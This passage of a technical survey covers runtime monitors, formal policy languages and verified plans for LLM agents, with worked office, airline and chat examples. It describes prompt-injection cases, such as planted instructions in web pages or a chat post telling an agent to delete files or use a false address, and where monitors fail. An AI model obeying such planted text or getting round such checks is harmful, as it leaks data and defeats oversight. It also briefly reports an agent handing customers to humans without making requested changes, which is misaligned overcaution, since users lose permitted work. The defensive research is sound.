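Schneider pointed out that the same rule becomes enforceable if it counts the agent's steps instead of seconds. A monitor can then stop the agent before it exceeds the limit, but the client still gets no answer.

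Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), built the problem with the clock into the theory. They divide events into *controllable* ones, which the monitor can prevent, and *only observable* ones, which it can record but not prevent. A monitor can enforce a rule if and only if three things are true:

- Every forbidden run has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair and that ends with a controllable event.
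- A program can decide whether any given finite trace is the beginning of a permitted run.
- The empty run, in which nothing happens, is permitted.

Basin and colleagues apply these conditions only to traces that could really occur, which excludes any trace in which time stops advancing. Their conditions can show whether a rule is enforceable, while Schneider's could show only that a rule was unenforceable.

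A monitor can enforce a rule that forbids logins for three units of time after a failure. It cannot prevent the failure or the passing of time, but only a login can break the rule, and the monitor can block logins. A monitor cannot enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three units of time after each request. If three ticks of the clock follow a request without a delivery, the rule is not yet broken, but the fourth tick breaks it, and no monitor can block a tick.

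A third case from the same paper could easily arise with agents. The rule is that after a failure, the system must undo its earlier steps in reverse order before doing anything else. A second failure halfway through the undoing breaks this rule, so a monitor that cannot prevent failures cannot enforce it.

For an agent, the division depends on where the executor is placed. Here is how it might look for the office agent with a web tool added.

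| Event | Can the executor prevent it? |
|---|---|
| `send_email` delivers a message | Yes |
| `read_file` opens a file | Yes |
| A script started by `run_shell` opens more files | Only by refusing to start the script or by confining it |
| A website returns a page with planted instructions | No |
| The model receives that page | Yes, if results pass through the executor |
| A client's request arrives | No |
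| A second passes | No |

When a tool runs on Anthropic's servers, as web search does, the deployer's application can usually observe the request and the result but not prevent either.

The monitor can't enforce the rule "never fetch a page that contains planted instructions", because the website's reply completes the violation and nobody can tell what the page contains before the reply arrives. It can enforce "after an outside page arrives, send nothing outside the company". Under this rule, the page only changes the monitor's state, and the violation is an email that the executor can refuse to send. This rule has the same structure as the login rule. Palumbo and colleagues make a similar distinction in FORGE, which checks actions such as emails before they take effect but records tool results only as context for later decisions.

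Confidential data can arrive in the same way. The office monitor moves to *exposed* when the agent asks for a confidential file, because the request names the file. If the agent could search a mailbox, nobody could tell from the request whether a confidential message would come back, so the monitor would have to change state when the result arrived. This would be enough to enforce the office rule, but not a rule that the agent must never receive confidential messages, unless the executor can inspect each result and withhold it from the model.

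Two classes do not cover every case. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) replaces them with a graded scale of control. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet et al., 2024) adds events that the monitor can cause, so its monitor, too, can do more than allow or refuse.

### Enforcing a stricter rule

When a rule is not enforceable, the usual solution is to enforce a stricter one that is. If P′ ⊆ P, a monitor that keeps every run inside P′ also keeps every run inside P. But it blocks the runs in P that are outside P′, even though the original rule permits them.

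The office rule is an example. The company presumably wants nothing a client receives to depend on the contents of the merger plan. That is a hyperproperty, since checking it means asking what the agent would have sent if the plan had been different. The rule "Send nothing outside after reading a confidential file" concerns single runs, and within one run it is sufficient, because emails sent before the agent reads the plan can't depend on its contents and no outside emails are sent afterwards. Schneider observed that mechanisms of this kind which claim to prevent leaks all similarly enforce a rule that is sufficient to prevent them.

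Under the stricter rule, the monitor refuses the harmless price-list email in the violating run. It refuses no harmless actions in the compliant run, so how many it refuses depends partly on the order in which the agent works.

Pandey and colleagues note that a single-run monitor that catches even one real leak must also reject a compliant run, because any single run complies when taken alone. Some rules can be enforced only by blocking the behavior they govern. In the delivery example, once the monitor has let a request in, it has to accept every later tick, so the only stricter rule it can enforce is one that accepts no requests.

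Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to enforce two stricter rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, and measured how much the rules hindered the agent. In some runs, tool results contain planted instructions. The underlying goal is that these instructions should not influence what the agent does. This is a hyperproperty, because checking it requires comparing runs with and without the planted text. The first rule, from an earlier system called FIDES that attaches sensitivity and trust labels to data, refuses any consequential action once untrusted content has entered the agent's context. The second, the team's own provenance rule, checks whether the user asked for the action and where details such as the recipient came from.

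| Rule enforced | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Provenance rule | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| FIDES rule | 33.2% | 0.6% |

All three agents also had the user's request repeated to them after each batch of tool results. The FIDES rule reduced task completion by another 29 percentage points, with very little benefit. Under a measure that ignores attempts FORGE had fully blocked, 0.3% of attacks succeeded with the FIDES rule and 0.2% with the provenance rule.

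These figures count completed tasks. They don't measure how many permitted actions each rule refused, because an agent may recover from a refusal or fail for another reason. The agent used GPT-4o, an old model, and the team compared its own rule with someone else's. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can complete far more tasks under one rule than under another with the same purpose.

Stricter rules also tend to block more work as a run goes on. With the office monitor, reading one confidential file early in the morning blocks outside email until the run ends. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect, known as label creep, by simulating teams of agents that pass data to one another. The simulations used no language model, and they measured the share of tool calls that carried a high-sensitivity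 label, which is only a proxy for refused work.

In a simulated task of 20 calls, 4 of them sensitive, sending all messages through a central agent raised the share of labelled calls by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. Dividing the task among more agents lowered the share, although in densely connected teams the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive calls to particular agents could also help. In the office, for example, one agent could handle the price list and another the merger plan. No arrangement removed the problem, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that some way of lifting labels is necessary.

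One way is to estimate which inputs influenced an action and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) reports that its estimator removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels on an agent based on Qwen3-8B, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. A company that relied on it would have fewer refusals but could no longer claim that the stricter rule always holds.

### A procedure for a new rule

Software can do some of this sorting. Basin and colleagues show that a program can always decide whether a rule is enforceable if the rule is written as a finite-state automaton or in a standard logic of time, though the computation may be very slow for large rules. For automata that also have an unlimited stack, no program can decide every case. WhyEnf, a tool by Hublet et al., recognizes many enforceable rules in a richer logic, but a rule that it fails to recognize may still be enforceable. For a rule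 in plain English, these questions are a reasonable start:

1. *Can one run break the rule?* Write down a run that does. If nobody could agree that it breaks the rule without seeing another run, the rule is a hyperproperty. Keep the secret from the agent, enforce a stricter rule about single runs, or compare runs offline.
2. *Is there a step after which nothing could put the run right?* If a later step always could, a monitor that only allows and refuses can't enforce the rule. Look for a part of it that forbids something. An agent that does nothing should also comply, because a monitor can always reduce an agent to doing nothing but can't make it act.
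3. *Can the executor refuse that step?* If the step is a tool result, an incoming message or a tick of the clock, go back to the last action that the executor could have refused and write the rule about that action.
4. *Can a program recognize the step in time?* It has only the trace so far and whatever facts the company supplies, such as file labels and lists of addresses.
5. *What does the final version refuse?* If the rule has become stricter along the way, run the agent on a sample of ordinary tasks with and without the monitor, and count the permitted actions it blocks as well as the tasks that fail.

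## Turning a rule into something a program can check

Once a company knows that a monitor could enforce its rule, someone has to write the rule in a form a program can evaluate. The rule "send nothing outside the company after reading a confidential file" can be written in at least three ways, and they don't all mean the same thing.

### The office rule in three notations

A rule that a program can check may consist of a trigger, a condition and a response. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes the rules of AgentSpec, a rule-enforcement system for agents, in roughly these terms.

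```
trigger:    the agent requests a call that sends something outside
condition:  exposed = true
response:   refuse the call and tell the agent why
```

The stored value `exposed` corresponds to the state of the four-line monitor. A second rule sets it when the agent requests a confidential file. Schneider uses a similar notation for security automata that are too large to draw. He stores the state in variables and lists commands that update them, each of which runs only if its condition is true.

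Another option is temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Its operator G means "from here to the end of the trace". For a trace of n events:

G φ holds at event i ⇔ φ holds at event j for every j with i ≤ j ≤ n

The office rule then takes one line:

G (ConfidentialRead → G ¬ExternalSend)

The formula means that if the agent reads a confidential file at any event, no event from that one on sends anything outside. This includes the read itself, which matters if a single `run_shell` command reads the merger plan and uploads it to an outside server. The formula forbids that command. The definition in the first section, which looked for a read at i and a send at j with i < j, permits it, and so does the four-line monitor. The word "after" leaves unclear whether the rule covers a read and a send in the same event, although nobody at the company would want the upload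 to succeed. In the trigger form, whether the command is blocked depends on which of the two rules runs first.

The third version uses Datalog to follow which data influenced which action. The one-line Datalog rule in the first section looked only at order. This one adapts the rules that Palumbo and colleagues wrote for FORGE:

```
HasSecret(e) :- ConfidentialRead(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
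Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The first line marks every event that reads a confidential file. The second marks every event that depends on a marked one, directly or through other events. The third denies any marked event that sends data outside.

### An email on which they disagree

In the violating run from the first section, the agent reads the price list, reads the merger plan, emails a summary to the director and then emails the price list to the client. Suppose the text of that last email comes entirely from the price list.

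| Version | Verdict on the email to the client | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, condition, response | Refuse | Reading the plan set `exposed` to true |
| Temporal formula | Violation | A confidential read came earlier |
| Datalog, with dependencies as FORGE records them | Deny | The plan was in the model's input |
| Datalog, with dependencies traced through the text | Allow | The text came only from the price list |

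The last two rows use the same rules with different facts. FORGE cautiously treats each message from a language model as dependent on everything in the model's message history, because once the model has read the plan, the plan could affect the email's wording or timing even if no sentence comes from it. As a result, for a single agent that keeps its whole history, following influence gives nearly the same verdicts as following order.

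The two approaches can give different results when agents divide the work. If a sales agent handles the price list and a finance agent handles the merger plan, a shared log could show the same events in the same order as if one agent had handled both. The temporal formula would still forbid the email to the client. But the Datalog rules allow it, because the sales agent never received the plan and FORGE's graph therefore contains no path from the plan to the email.

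### Choosing between them

The trigger form maps directly to a hook that runs before a tool call, and the rule's owner can read it. It also specifies what happens after an attempted violation, which the temporal formula leaves open. But it can check only the history that someone thought to store. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows, like those insurers now use, in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy. One of its four categories is the cumulative sum, where individually acceptable amounts add up to an unacceptable total.

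Standard tools can turn a temporal formula into an automaton, so nobody has to write the bookkeeping by hand. Schneider points out that existing verification tools can also analyse such automata. In the basic logic, however, ExternalSend is only true or false at each event, so a rule about sending twice to *the same* client needs an extension with variables.

Datalog can relate events to files, people and approvals, and it can follow chains of any length. Palumbo and colleagues note that evaluation always finishes on a finite set of facts, in time polynomial in the number of facts. But this approach needs accurate dependency facts, because an extra dependency causes unnecessary refusals and a missing one hides a real influence. A company that cannot get reliable dependency facts should use the order-based rule, which is stricter but needs much less information.

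A policy language that can only permit or deny actions cannot express a rule that requires one. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that the policy languages in current agent frameworks have this limitation. The language it proposes adds obligations, which are duties to act, and dispensations.

### Tying the words to events

All three versions use terms such as ExternalSend without defining them. As Schneider warned, Send has to cover every way of sending a message, so whoever writes the rule has to find all of those ways, and all the ways of reading too.

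For the office agent, the search might produce a list like this.

| Word | Obvious case | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Send | A call to `send_email` | An upload from the shell, a calendar invitation, a web request with data in its address, a file saved where a client can open it |
| Outside | An address at a client's domain | A mailing list with outside members, a hidden-copy recipient |
| Confidential | A file with a confidentiality label | An unlabelled copy, a summary that the agent saved last week |

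Nobody can be sure that such a list is complete, so it helps to decide what happens when an entry is missing. Datalog treats any fact that it cannot derive as false. If nobody has labelled the merger plan, there is no ConfidentialRead fact and the email goes out. The author can reverse this:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Earlier(e, a), FileRead(e), not PublicFile(e).
```

Now an unlabelled file counts as confidential, so a forgotten label causes a refusal instead of a leak. The rule can handle sending the same way, by listing the tools known not to send anything and treating every other tool as a sender.

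Facts about conversations are harder to obtain. One of Palumbo and colleagues' airline rules denies a booking with checked bags unless the customer asked for bags, so a program must work out from the chat whether the customer did. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which presents a competing system, criticises their published airline policy for relying on keyword searches, which fail when people phrase things differently. If the keyword list contained only "bag" and "luggage", the monitor would deny the booking of a customer who wrote "I'll have two suitcases".

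A language model handles paraphrase better. A different paper also called *PolicyGuard* (2026), on contract review, links each predicate to a true-or-false question about the document. A model answers the questions, and ordinary logic combines the answers. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) similarly divide a policy into narrow questions for small models, programs that extract plain facts, and code that combines the results. They report the highest average accuracy for this approach among the methods they compared. The combining step is deterministic but its inputs are not, so the condition that observations be faithful now also covers the model's answers.

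### Translation by a model

Companies with long policy documents will want a model to translate them into formal rules. Palumbo and colleagues offer this in FORGE but say that the translation carries no formal guarantee. They list three ways it can fail, and each is easy to reproduce with the office rule.

- *An omitted clause.* `Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a).` has lost the part about confidential files and blocks all outside email.
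- *An invented rule.* `Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), HasAttachment(a).` has no basis in the original sentence.
- *A misread condition.* `Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Earlier(a, e), ConfidentialRead(e).` has the two events in the wrong order. It denies a send that comes before a confidential read. When the monitor evaluates the send, no later event exists yet, so this rule never denies anything.

They propose two checks: *coverage*, which tests whether each requirement in the text has at least one formal rule representing it, and *faithfulness*, which tests whether the text justifies each formal rule. The coverage check finds the omitted clause only if the reviewer goes clause by clause, because there is already a rule about outside email. The faithfulness check finds the invented rule. The misread condition passes the coverage check and could easily pass a quick faithfulness check, because all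 the right words are there.

Testing the rules on example runs exposes the reversed rule, which lets the client's email through on the violating run, and the rule with the omitted clause, which blocks the permitted email on the compliant run. But if none of the emails has an attachment, the invented rule gives no wrong verdict on either run, so example runs cannot replace the faithfulness check. Schneider recommends testing any formalisation this way, and also deriving its consequences and comparing them with the informal requirement. Mazza and Levi automate part of the work by generating examples that target places where the program departs from the policy.

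A failed check can also reveal a problem in the original policy. Two careful translators may disagree about the single-command upload because the policy's wording is ambiguous, and then someone at the company has to decide what it means.

*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) separates extracting a rule from choosing where to enforce it. Its system turns policy text into structured rules, which other tools can convert into the format of a particular policy engine or guardrail. A reviewer can check the structured rule once, but each conversion can introduce an error.

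### Company policy compiled into guard code

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) tested the whole process of turning a policy document into running checks. It used the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. The agent has 14 tools, 6 of which change bookings or other records.

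A language model first links passages of the policy to tools. One passage allows a cancellation within 24 hours of booking or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, economy passengers need travel insurance. The customer must confirm in every case. The model links these conditions to `cancel_reservation`, splits them into separate rules, and writes examples of requests that follow or break them. It sets aside any rule that a program could not check before the call and records the reason for an expert. A person can then review the result in an interface that highlights the parts of the policy that no rule covers yet.

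A second model writes a guard function for each tool. The guard can inspect the call's arguments, the chat history and read-only data, such as the number of free seats. The system turns the examples into tests and has the model revise its code until the tests pass or the attempts run out. When the agent later requests the tool, the guard runs first. If it finds a violation, the agent receives an explanation instead of a result.

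Zwerdling and colleagues measured each stage separately. They had linked passages to tools by hand, and GPT-4o found 77% of those links, while 88% of the links it proposed were correct. Its F1 score, which balances the two measures, was 0.80, and it fell to between 0.65 and 0.73 when they added irrelevant policies to the document. They care most about missed links, since an expert can delete a wrong link more easily than notice a missing one.

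The guard code was checked with 61 handwritten tests. Guards written by GPT-4.1 passed 82% of the tests on average when based on the handmade links and 75% when based on GPT-4o's links. Guards written by GPT-4o passed only 31%. Failures were more common on tests of permitted calls because invented code often stopped the guard from finishing.

In the final experiment, the agent made ten attempts at each of the 22 tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. With the automatically built guards, its average success rate rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the number of tasks on which it succeeded all ten times rose from 5 to 11. Showing the agent the policy again before every action raised that number only from 5 to 6.

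That is good evidence that guards work better than reminders, at least for the models of the time. It provides little evidence of how much the guards would hinder ordinary customers, because the experiment left out the other 28 tasks. The failed tests suggest that the guards would sometimes refuse permitted calls. The paper's claim that deployed guards will prevent violations is also too strong for code that fails a quarter of its tests. A human review before deployment could fix some of these faults, but the experiment did not measure its effect.

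The guards also cannot detect a missing action. If the policy requires the agent to cancel a flight and the agent never calls the tool, no guard runs. *PolicyGuide* (2026) addresses this by turning the policy into a graph of required steps and guiding the agent through them. The guard method is also available in a product. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* documents a component that generates guard code from rules in ordinary language.

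*PolicyLLM* (2026) applies a similar method to a model's text output. It translates a policy into decision graphs, checks them with Z3, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true together, and then applies them to each output. On a benchmark of policy compliance, it had the best results of ten methods, with a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.72, so it missed 28% of what it should have found. Z3 can't recover a clause that the translation dropped, because it examines only the formal conditions. On a separate test of hallucination, the system produced no unsupported claims, while the alternatives had rates of 0.20 to 0.55. Its developers call this result specific to the benchmark.

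### Checking the policy before anyone relies on it

Formal rules can also be compared with one another before the agent runs. Palumbo and colleagues list three checks for Datalog policies: finding contradictions between allow and deny rules, finding redundant rules, and finding the conditions under which the policy allows a sensitive action. For recursive rules like those for HasSecret, these checks cannot always give a complete answer.

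Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, avoids this problem by leaving out features that would make analysis impossible, such as general loops. A Cedar policy permits or forbids a *principal* (whoever makes the request) to perform an action on a resource. The office rule could look like this:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"SendEmail", resource);

forbid(principal, action == Action::"SendEmail", resource)
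when { context.external && context.exposed };
```

Cedar denies a request unless some policy permits it, and a matching `forbid` overrides every `permit`. It bases each decision only on the policies and the data the application supplies with the request, so the application must track whether the agent is *exposed*.

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes two tools for checking policies. The validator compares policies with a schema, which lists the types of data that the application uses. It catches misspelled names and warns about a policy that can never apply or always applies. Catching misspellings matters because Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation. If the `forbid` policy above contained the typo `context.expsed`, every outside email would trigger the error, Cedar would skip the policy, and the `permit` would let the email out. The validator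 would reject the misspelling beforehand.

The other tool translates policies into logical formulas and uses a solver to check whether two sets of policies ever give different decisions on the same request. If they do, it produces an example of such a request. In one case, the developers of a to-do list application replace a general permission and a ban on interns creating lists with a single permission that excludes interns. The solver finds an intern who could previously view his own lists and now cannot. Excluding interns only from creating lists fixes the mistake. In the team's experiments, encoding and solving such a check took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

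This one comparison can handle all three of the checks above:

- *Redundancy.* Remove a policy and compare the sets. If they are equivalent, it had no effect.
- *Contradiction.* Cedar always reaches a decision, because `forbid` wins, but a `permit` may be useless if other policies forbid everything it covers. Removing it leaves an equivalent set.
- *Conditions for allowing.* To find out whether any email can leave while `exposed` is true, add a policy forbidding exactly that and compare. If the sets differ, the solver's example is an email that the original policies would have allowed.

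The comparison covers only what Cedar can express. It would miss the conflict between the office rule and a duty to answer every client, because Cedar cannot express the duty.

### What verifying Cedar's evaluator leaves unproved

The evaluator is the program that applies the policies to a request. Cedar's developers modeled it in Lean, the language David and colleagues used for their theorem, and proved that a matching `forbid` always causes a denial, that nothing is allowed without a matching `permit`, and that the order of the policies doesn't affect the result. They also proved that a policy accepted by the validator causes no type errors if the application's data fits the schema. They found four bugs while working on the proofs about the validator.

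The proofs cover only the model, however, while applications run a separate program written in Rust. The model has 1,673 lines and the production code has 15,693, according to *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024). To check that the two versions give the same answers, the team tests both every day on millions of randomly generated policies and requests. It also tests properties of the Rust code directly. Together, these tests had found 21 bugs by the time of the paper.

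Testing also missed some errors. One was in the Rust evaluator's `in` operation, which determines, for example, whether a person belongs to a team. The random tests never produced an input that exposed it, and the developers have since fixed it. The parser, which reads the text of a policy, has no Lean model, and for a time it accepted some malformed policies. The status of the solver tool was less clear in 2024. Cutler and colleagues call its translation into logic verified, while Disselkoen and colleagues were still writing the Lean model for it.

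The proofs also don't cover the application, which has to supply correct facts, ask for a decision before sending each email, and obey the answer. They don't show whether the two policies above express what the company wanted, either.

### Rules like "be considerate"

Some rules cannot be turned into something a program can check. A monitor could in principle enforce "be considerate to clients", since it can hold each email before it is sent, but no program can recognise an inconsiderate email from plain facts. *From Alignment to Access Control* argues more generally that some policies cannot be enforced deterministically and depend on a model's judgement, while others need hard guarantees that such judgement cannot give.

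A company can separate out the parts of considerateness that a program can check. "No more than one reminder per client per day" and "no email to clients at night" are easy to formalise, and an agent that follows both will avoid some rudeness. It can still send an insulting email during the day, so the company should list these rules under their own names and not as a definition of considerateness.

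For the rest, the company can keep the sentence in the prompt as guidance, as SpecHarness does with advisory requirements, or have a person approve sensitive messages. It can also ask a second model whether each draft is considerate, preferably through narrow questions such as "Does this email blame the client?" Those answers will sometimes be wrong, so the model should be allowed to hold back an email but never to release one that a formal rule forbids. A mistake then causes a delay or a rude email. If the model could also grant exceptions, an attacker who persuaded it that an email was harmless could leak the merger plan.

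## Proving compliance before the agent runs

A monitor checks one run as it happens, whereas a specification-level guarantee covers every run of the modelled system, as long as the stated assumptions about the environment and the executor hold.

The word "modelled" matters because a proof is always about a description of the agent, such as a plan or a set of equations. Let M be the set of runs that the description allows. As before, A is the set of runs the deployed agent can produce, and P is the set the policy permits. The company needs two inclusions:

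A ⊆ M ⊆ P

The proof establishes M ⊆ P but assumes A ⊆ M, which means that the real agent never does anything the description leaves out. If the description lists a tool as read-only but the tool also deletes files, A ⊆ M fails and the proof no longer covers the deployed agent.

The proof about the office monitor in the first section had this form. It assumed the language model could request anything and relied only on the monitor's four lines to establish compliance. Other proofs include a description of the agent's planned actions, so they can reveal a problem before the first tool call.

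### What analysis, monitoring and rewriting can each enforce

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares three ways of making an untrusted program follow a policy. Static analysis accepts or rejects the program before it runs, and must decide in finite time. A monitor watches the program while it runs and intervenes to prevent violations. Rewriting modifies the program before it runs so that it complies, without changing the behavior of a program that already complied.

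| Mechanism | A policy it can enforce | A policy it cannot enforce exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | The program stops within 100 steps | The program never writes to the disk's boot sector |
| Monitoring | The program never writes to the disk's boot sector | A secret file's existence never affects the program |
| Rewriting | A secret file's existence never affects the program | The program stops on at least one input |

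An analysis can determine whether a program complies with the 100-step policy by trying every input the program could read in that time. It cannot do this for all programs under the boot-sector policy, because a program might compute for any length of time before its first forbidden write. A monitor can enforce the boot-sector policy simply by blocking that write when the program attempts it.

The secret-file policy compares the program's behaviour with what it would have been without the file. That makes it a hyperproperty, which no monitor can enforce exactly. A rewriter can instead change the program so that its directory listings omit the file. This doesn't affect programs that would have ignored the file, and it prevents the others from reacting to it. Similarly, giving the scheduling assistant only the free and busy times prevents the leak, so nobody has to detect it.

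In this theory, a monitor can enforce every policy that static analysis can, because it can run the analysis at the program's first step. Hamlen and colleagues add that this assumes the monitor and the analysis have the same information, and that static analysis may still be the better engineering choice. Static analysis doesn't slow the program down, and it finds problems before there is any half-finished work to undo.

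A language model is hard to analyse statically because nobody has a practical way to derive its future tool calls from its billions of parameters. Designers therefore have the model write its plan as a short program and analyse that program instead. They also restrict the language the plan is written in, so that the analysis doesn't have to handle arbitrary programs.

### Soteria, from policy to verified plan

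He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, built a system of this kind for agents that handle customer requests and files. They use "executor" for the language model that requests tool calls once there is a plan. Here that model is the *acting model*, and the executor is still the software that carries out the calls. The system works as follows:

1. *Preparing the rules.* A language model drafts formal rules from the policy documents and tool descriptions, and people correct them. Each tool gets a contract, which states what must be true of its inputs and what will then be true of its result. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks.
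2. *Planning.* For each task, a model writes a plan made of states and tool calls, with conditions that decide which call comes next. It can include ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds.
3. *Verification.* Dafny, an automated program verifier, checks that every call meets its tool's contract, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it satisfies the policy.
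4. *Retries.* If a check fails, the planner receives the reason and tries again, up to eight times. If no plan passes every check, the system uses the one that passed the most.
5. *Checks during the run.* A monitor compares each proposed call with the contracts and the policy, and blocks any call that would break them.
6. *Recovery.* After a block, the acting model gets the reason and an outline of the remaining steps.

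One of the airline rules says that the agent must check whether any flight on a reservation has already departed before cancelling it. In formal terms:

∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true

For every cancellation c, there must be an earlier check c′ on the same reservation that returned "true", meaning that nobody has flown. Suppose the planner writes this, shown here in simplified form:

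```
resv = call(Get-Resv, rid)
hrs  = call(Hours-Diff, resv.ts, time)
if hrs <= 24:  call(Cancel-Resv, rid, reason)
else:          stop, request not permitted
```

Dafny verifies the plan by recording the calls made along each path in an imaginary log. On the path where the booking is recent, the final log contains one cancellation and no departure check, so the formula is false and Dafny rejects the plan. To fix this, the planner must add the check and branch on its result, because the tool might return "false".

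In the office example, verification would reject the plan behind the violating run before the agent opened any file. The planner could then put the client's email first, as in the compliant run, so that both emails would go out without breaking the rule.

Verified plans can also include steps that a monitor can't force an agent to take. In the file-handling tasks, an agent that writes a file must later read it back. Dafny can reject a plan that leaves out the read on any successful path. The acting model might still stop early, in which case the system detects the missing read only at the end.

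### How well Soteria worked

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models and compared it with three other protection systems and an agent with no guardrail. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without breaking any formal rule, first for the best alternative and then for Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon (files and documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
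| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

No run under Soteria broke a rule, while the alternatives broke at least one rule in 7% or more of tasks. But the researchers scored compliance with the same formulas that Soteria's monitor enforces, so a perfect score mainly confirms that the monitor works as built. They also corrected and added formulas while auditing the results. If a formula misstates the airline's policy, a run can break the policy and still count as compliant.

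The success figures depend on those formulas too, because a completed task counts as a failure if the agent violated one. When violations are ignored, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks with no guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria, while Haiku 4.5 completed 16.3% and 9.3%. The abstract's claim that safety and utility "need not be traded off" therefore doesn't hold for these two models on Toolathlon. On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria matched or beat every alternative even when violations were ignored.

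Part of the retail gain has little to do with safety. Without guardrails, Opus 4.6 often looked up everything it needed and then handed the customer to a human instead of making the change. It made the change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one, compared with all of them when it had a plan that named the action.

The gains may also be less stable than the table suggests. In five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, an alternative, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria also cost more in conversations because it made a new plan at every turn. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost $0.125, compared with $0.031 with no guardrail. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, Soteria was usually cheaper than the alternatives.

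### Why the runtime check stays

He and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the monitor. Some formulas may remain unproved when the retries run out, which breaks the chain A ⊆ M ⊆ P at M ⊆ P. The acting model may also deviate from the plan even when the proof is complete, which breaks the chain at A ⊆ M.

In the paper's own tests on the 50 airline tasks, agents with unverified plans committed 13 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 27 with Gemini 3 Flash. Verification and sub-plans lowered these numbers only to 12 and 22, while adding the monitor brought both to zero. In a related test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification, so most of that model's remaining violations probably came from leaving a verified plan. In this experiment, the proof by itself did little to prevent violations and was more useful for helping the agent finish its work within the rules.

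The system has a strict mode that prevents departures from the plan by allowing only the calls the plan lists next. If a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, but the plan covers only the cancellation, strict mode blocks the harmless lookup. The normal mode lets the acting model choose its own calls and relies on the monitor to stop the forbidden ones.

The proof also assumes that the tools behave as their contracts specify. The system tests this assumption during the run by comparing each tool's result with its contract. If a cancellation tool returns a reservation that isn't cancelled, the system aborts the run, because any conclusion that depended on the contract is unreliable. Aborting can't undo the faulty call, but it stops the agent from acting on a false description of what happened.

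### CaMeL

Soteria's proof concerns company procedures. CaMeL, published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, was designed to deal with planted instructions and uses a different separation. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's design in detail. One language model receives the user's trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material, such as web pages and incoming messages, and extracts the data the program needs. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

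Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him a meeting time:

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant(f"Extract Bob's email from: {messages}", EmailAddress)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An attacker who posts "delete all files" in the channel can't get any files deleted, because the program has no step that deletes files and the model that reads the post can't add one. The attacker could still post a false address for Bob, so the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and carries those records over to any value computed from it. A policy function checks the records before each tool call. If the policy requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, the interpreter blocks the message.

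This design can be more precise than the office rule. The model that wrote the program never read the merger plan, so the plan can't have influenced an email's wording through that model's memory. If the email's text came only from the price list, the interpreter can establish that and allow the email to go to the client, even after another step has read the plan. FORGE would deny the same email if one agent had read both files.

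But in the chat program, the policy also blocks the legitimate message, because Bob's real address comes from the same untrusted channel as a false one. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attacks. It completed 49 and blocked at least 17 others. Most of the remaining failures came from programs that didn't do what the user wanted. The experiment had no unprotected agent for comparison, so we can't tell how many tasks failed because of the protection.

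Other papers disagree about how much task performance CaMeL loses. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs in which CaMeL stopped every attack with its policies on but suffered a "utility collapse", while attacks got through with the policies off. The new runs used different models, so the loss may depend heavily on how well a model writes programs for the interpreter. A company would have to measure the loss on its own tasks.

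### What CaMeL leaves uncovered

Fixing the program in advance gives no protection if the program lets a document determine which tools the agent calls. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, the agent wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, and the file's text determined which branches ran. With the policies off, an attacker could direct the agent through the file. The CaMeL paper excludes such attacks from its threat model because the user asked the agent to obey the file.

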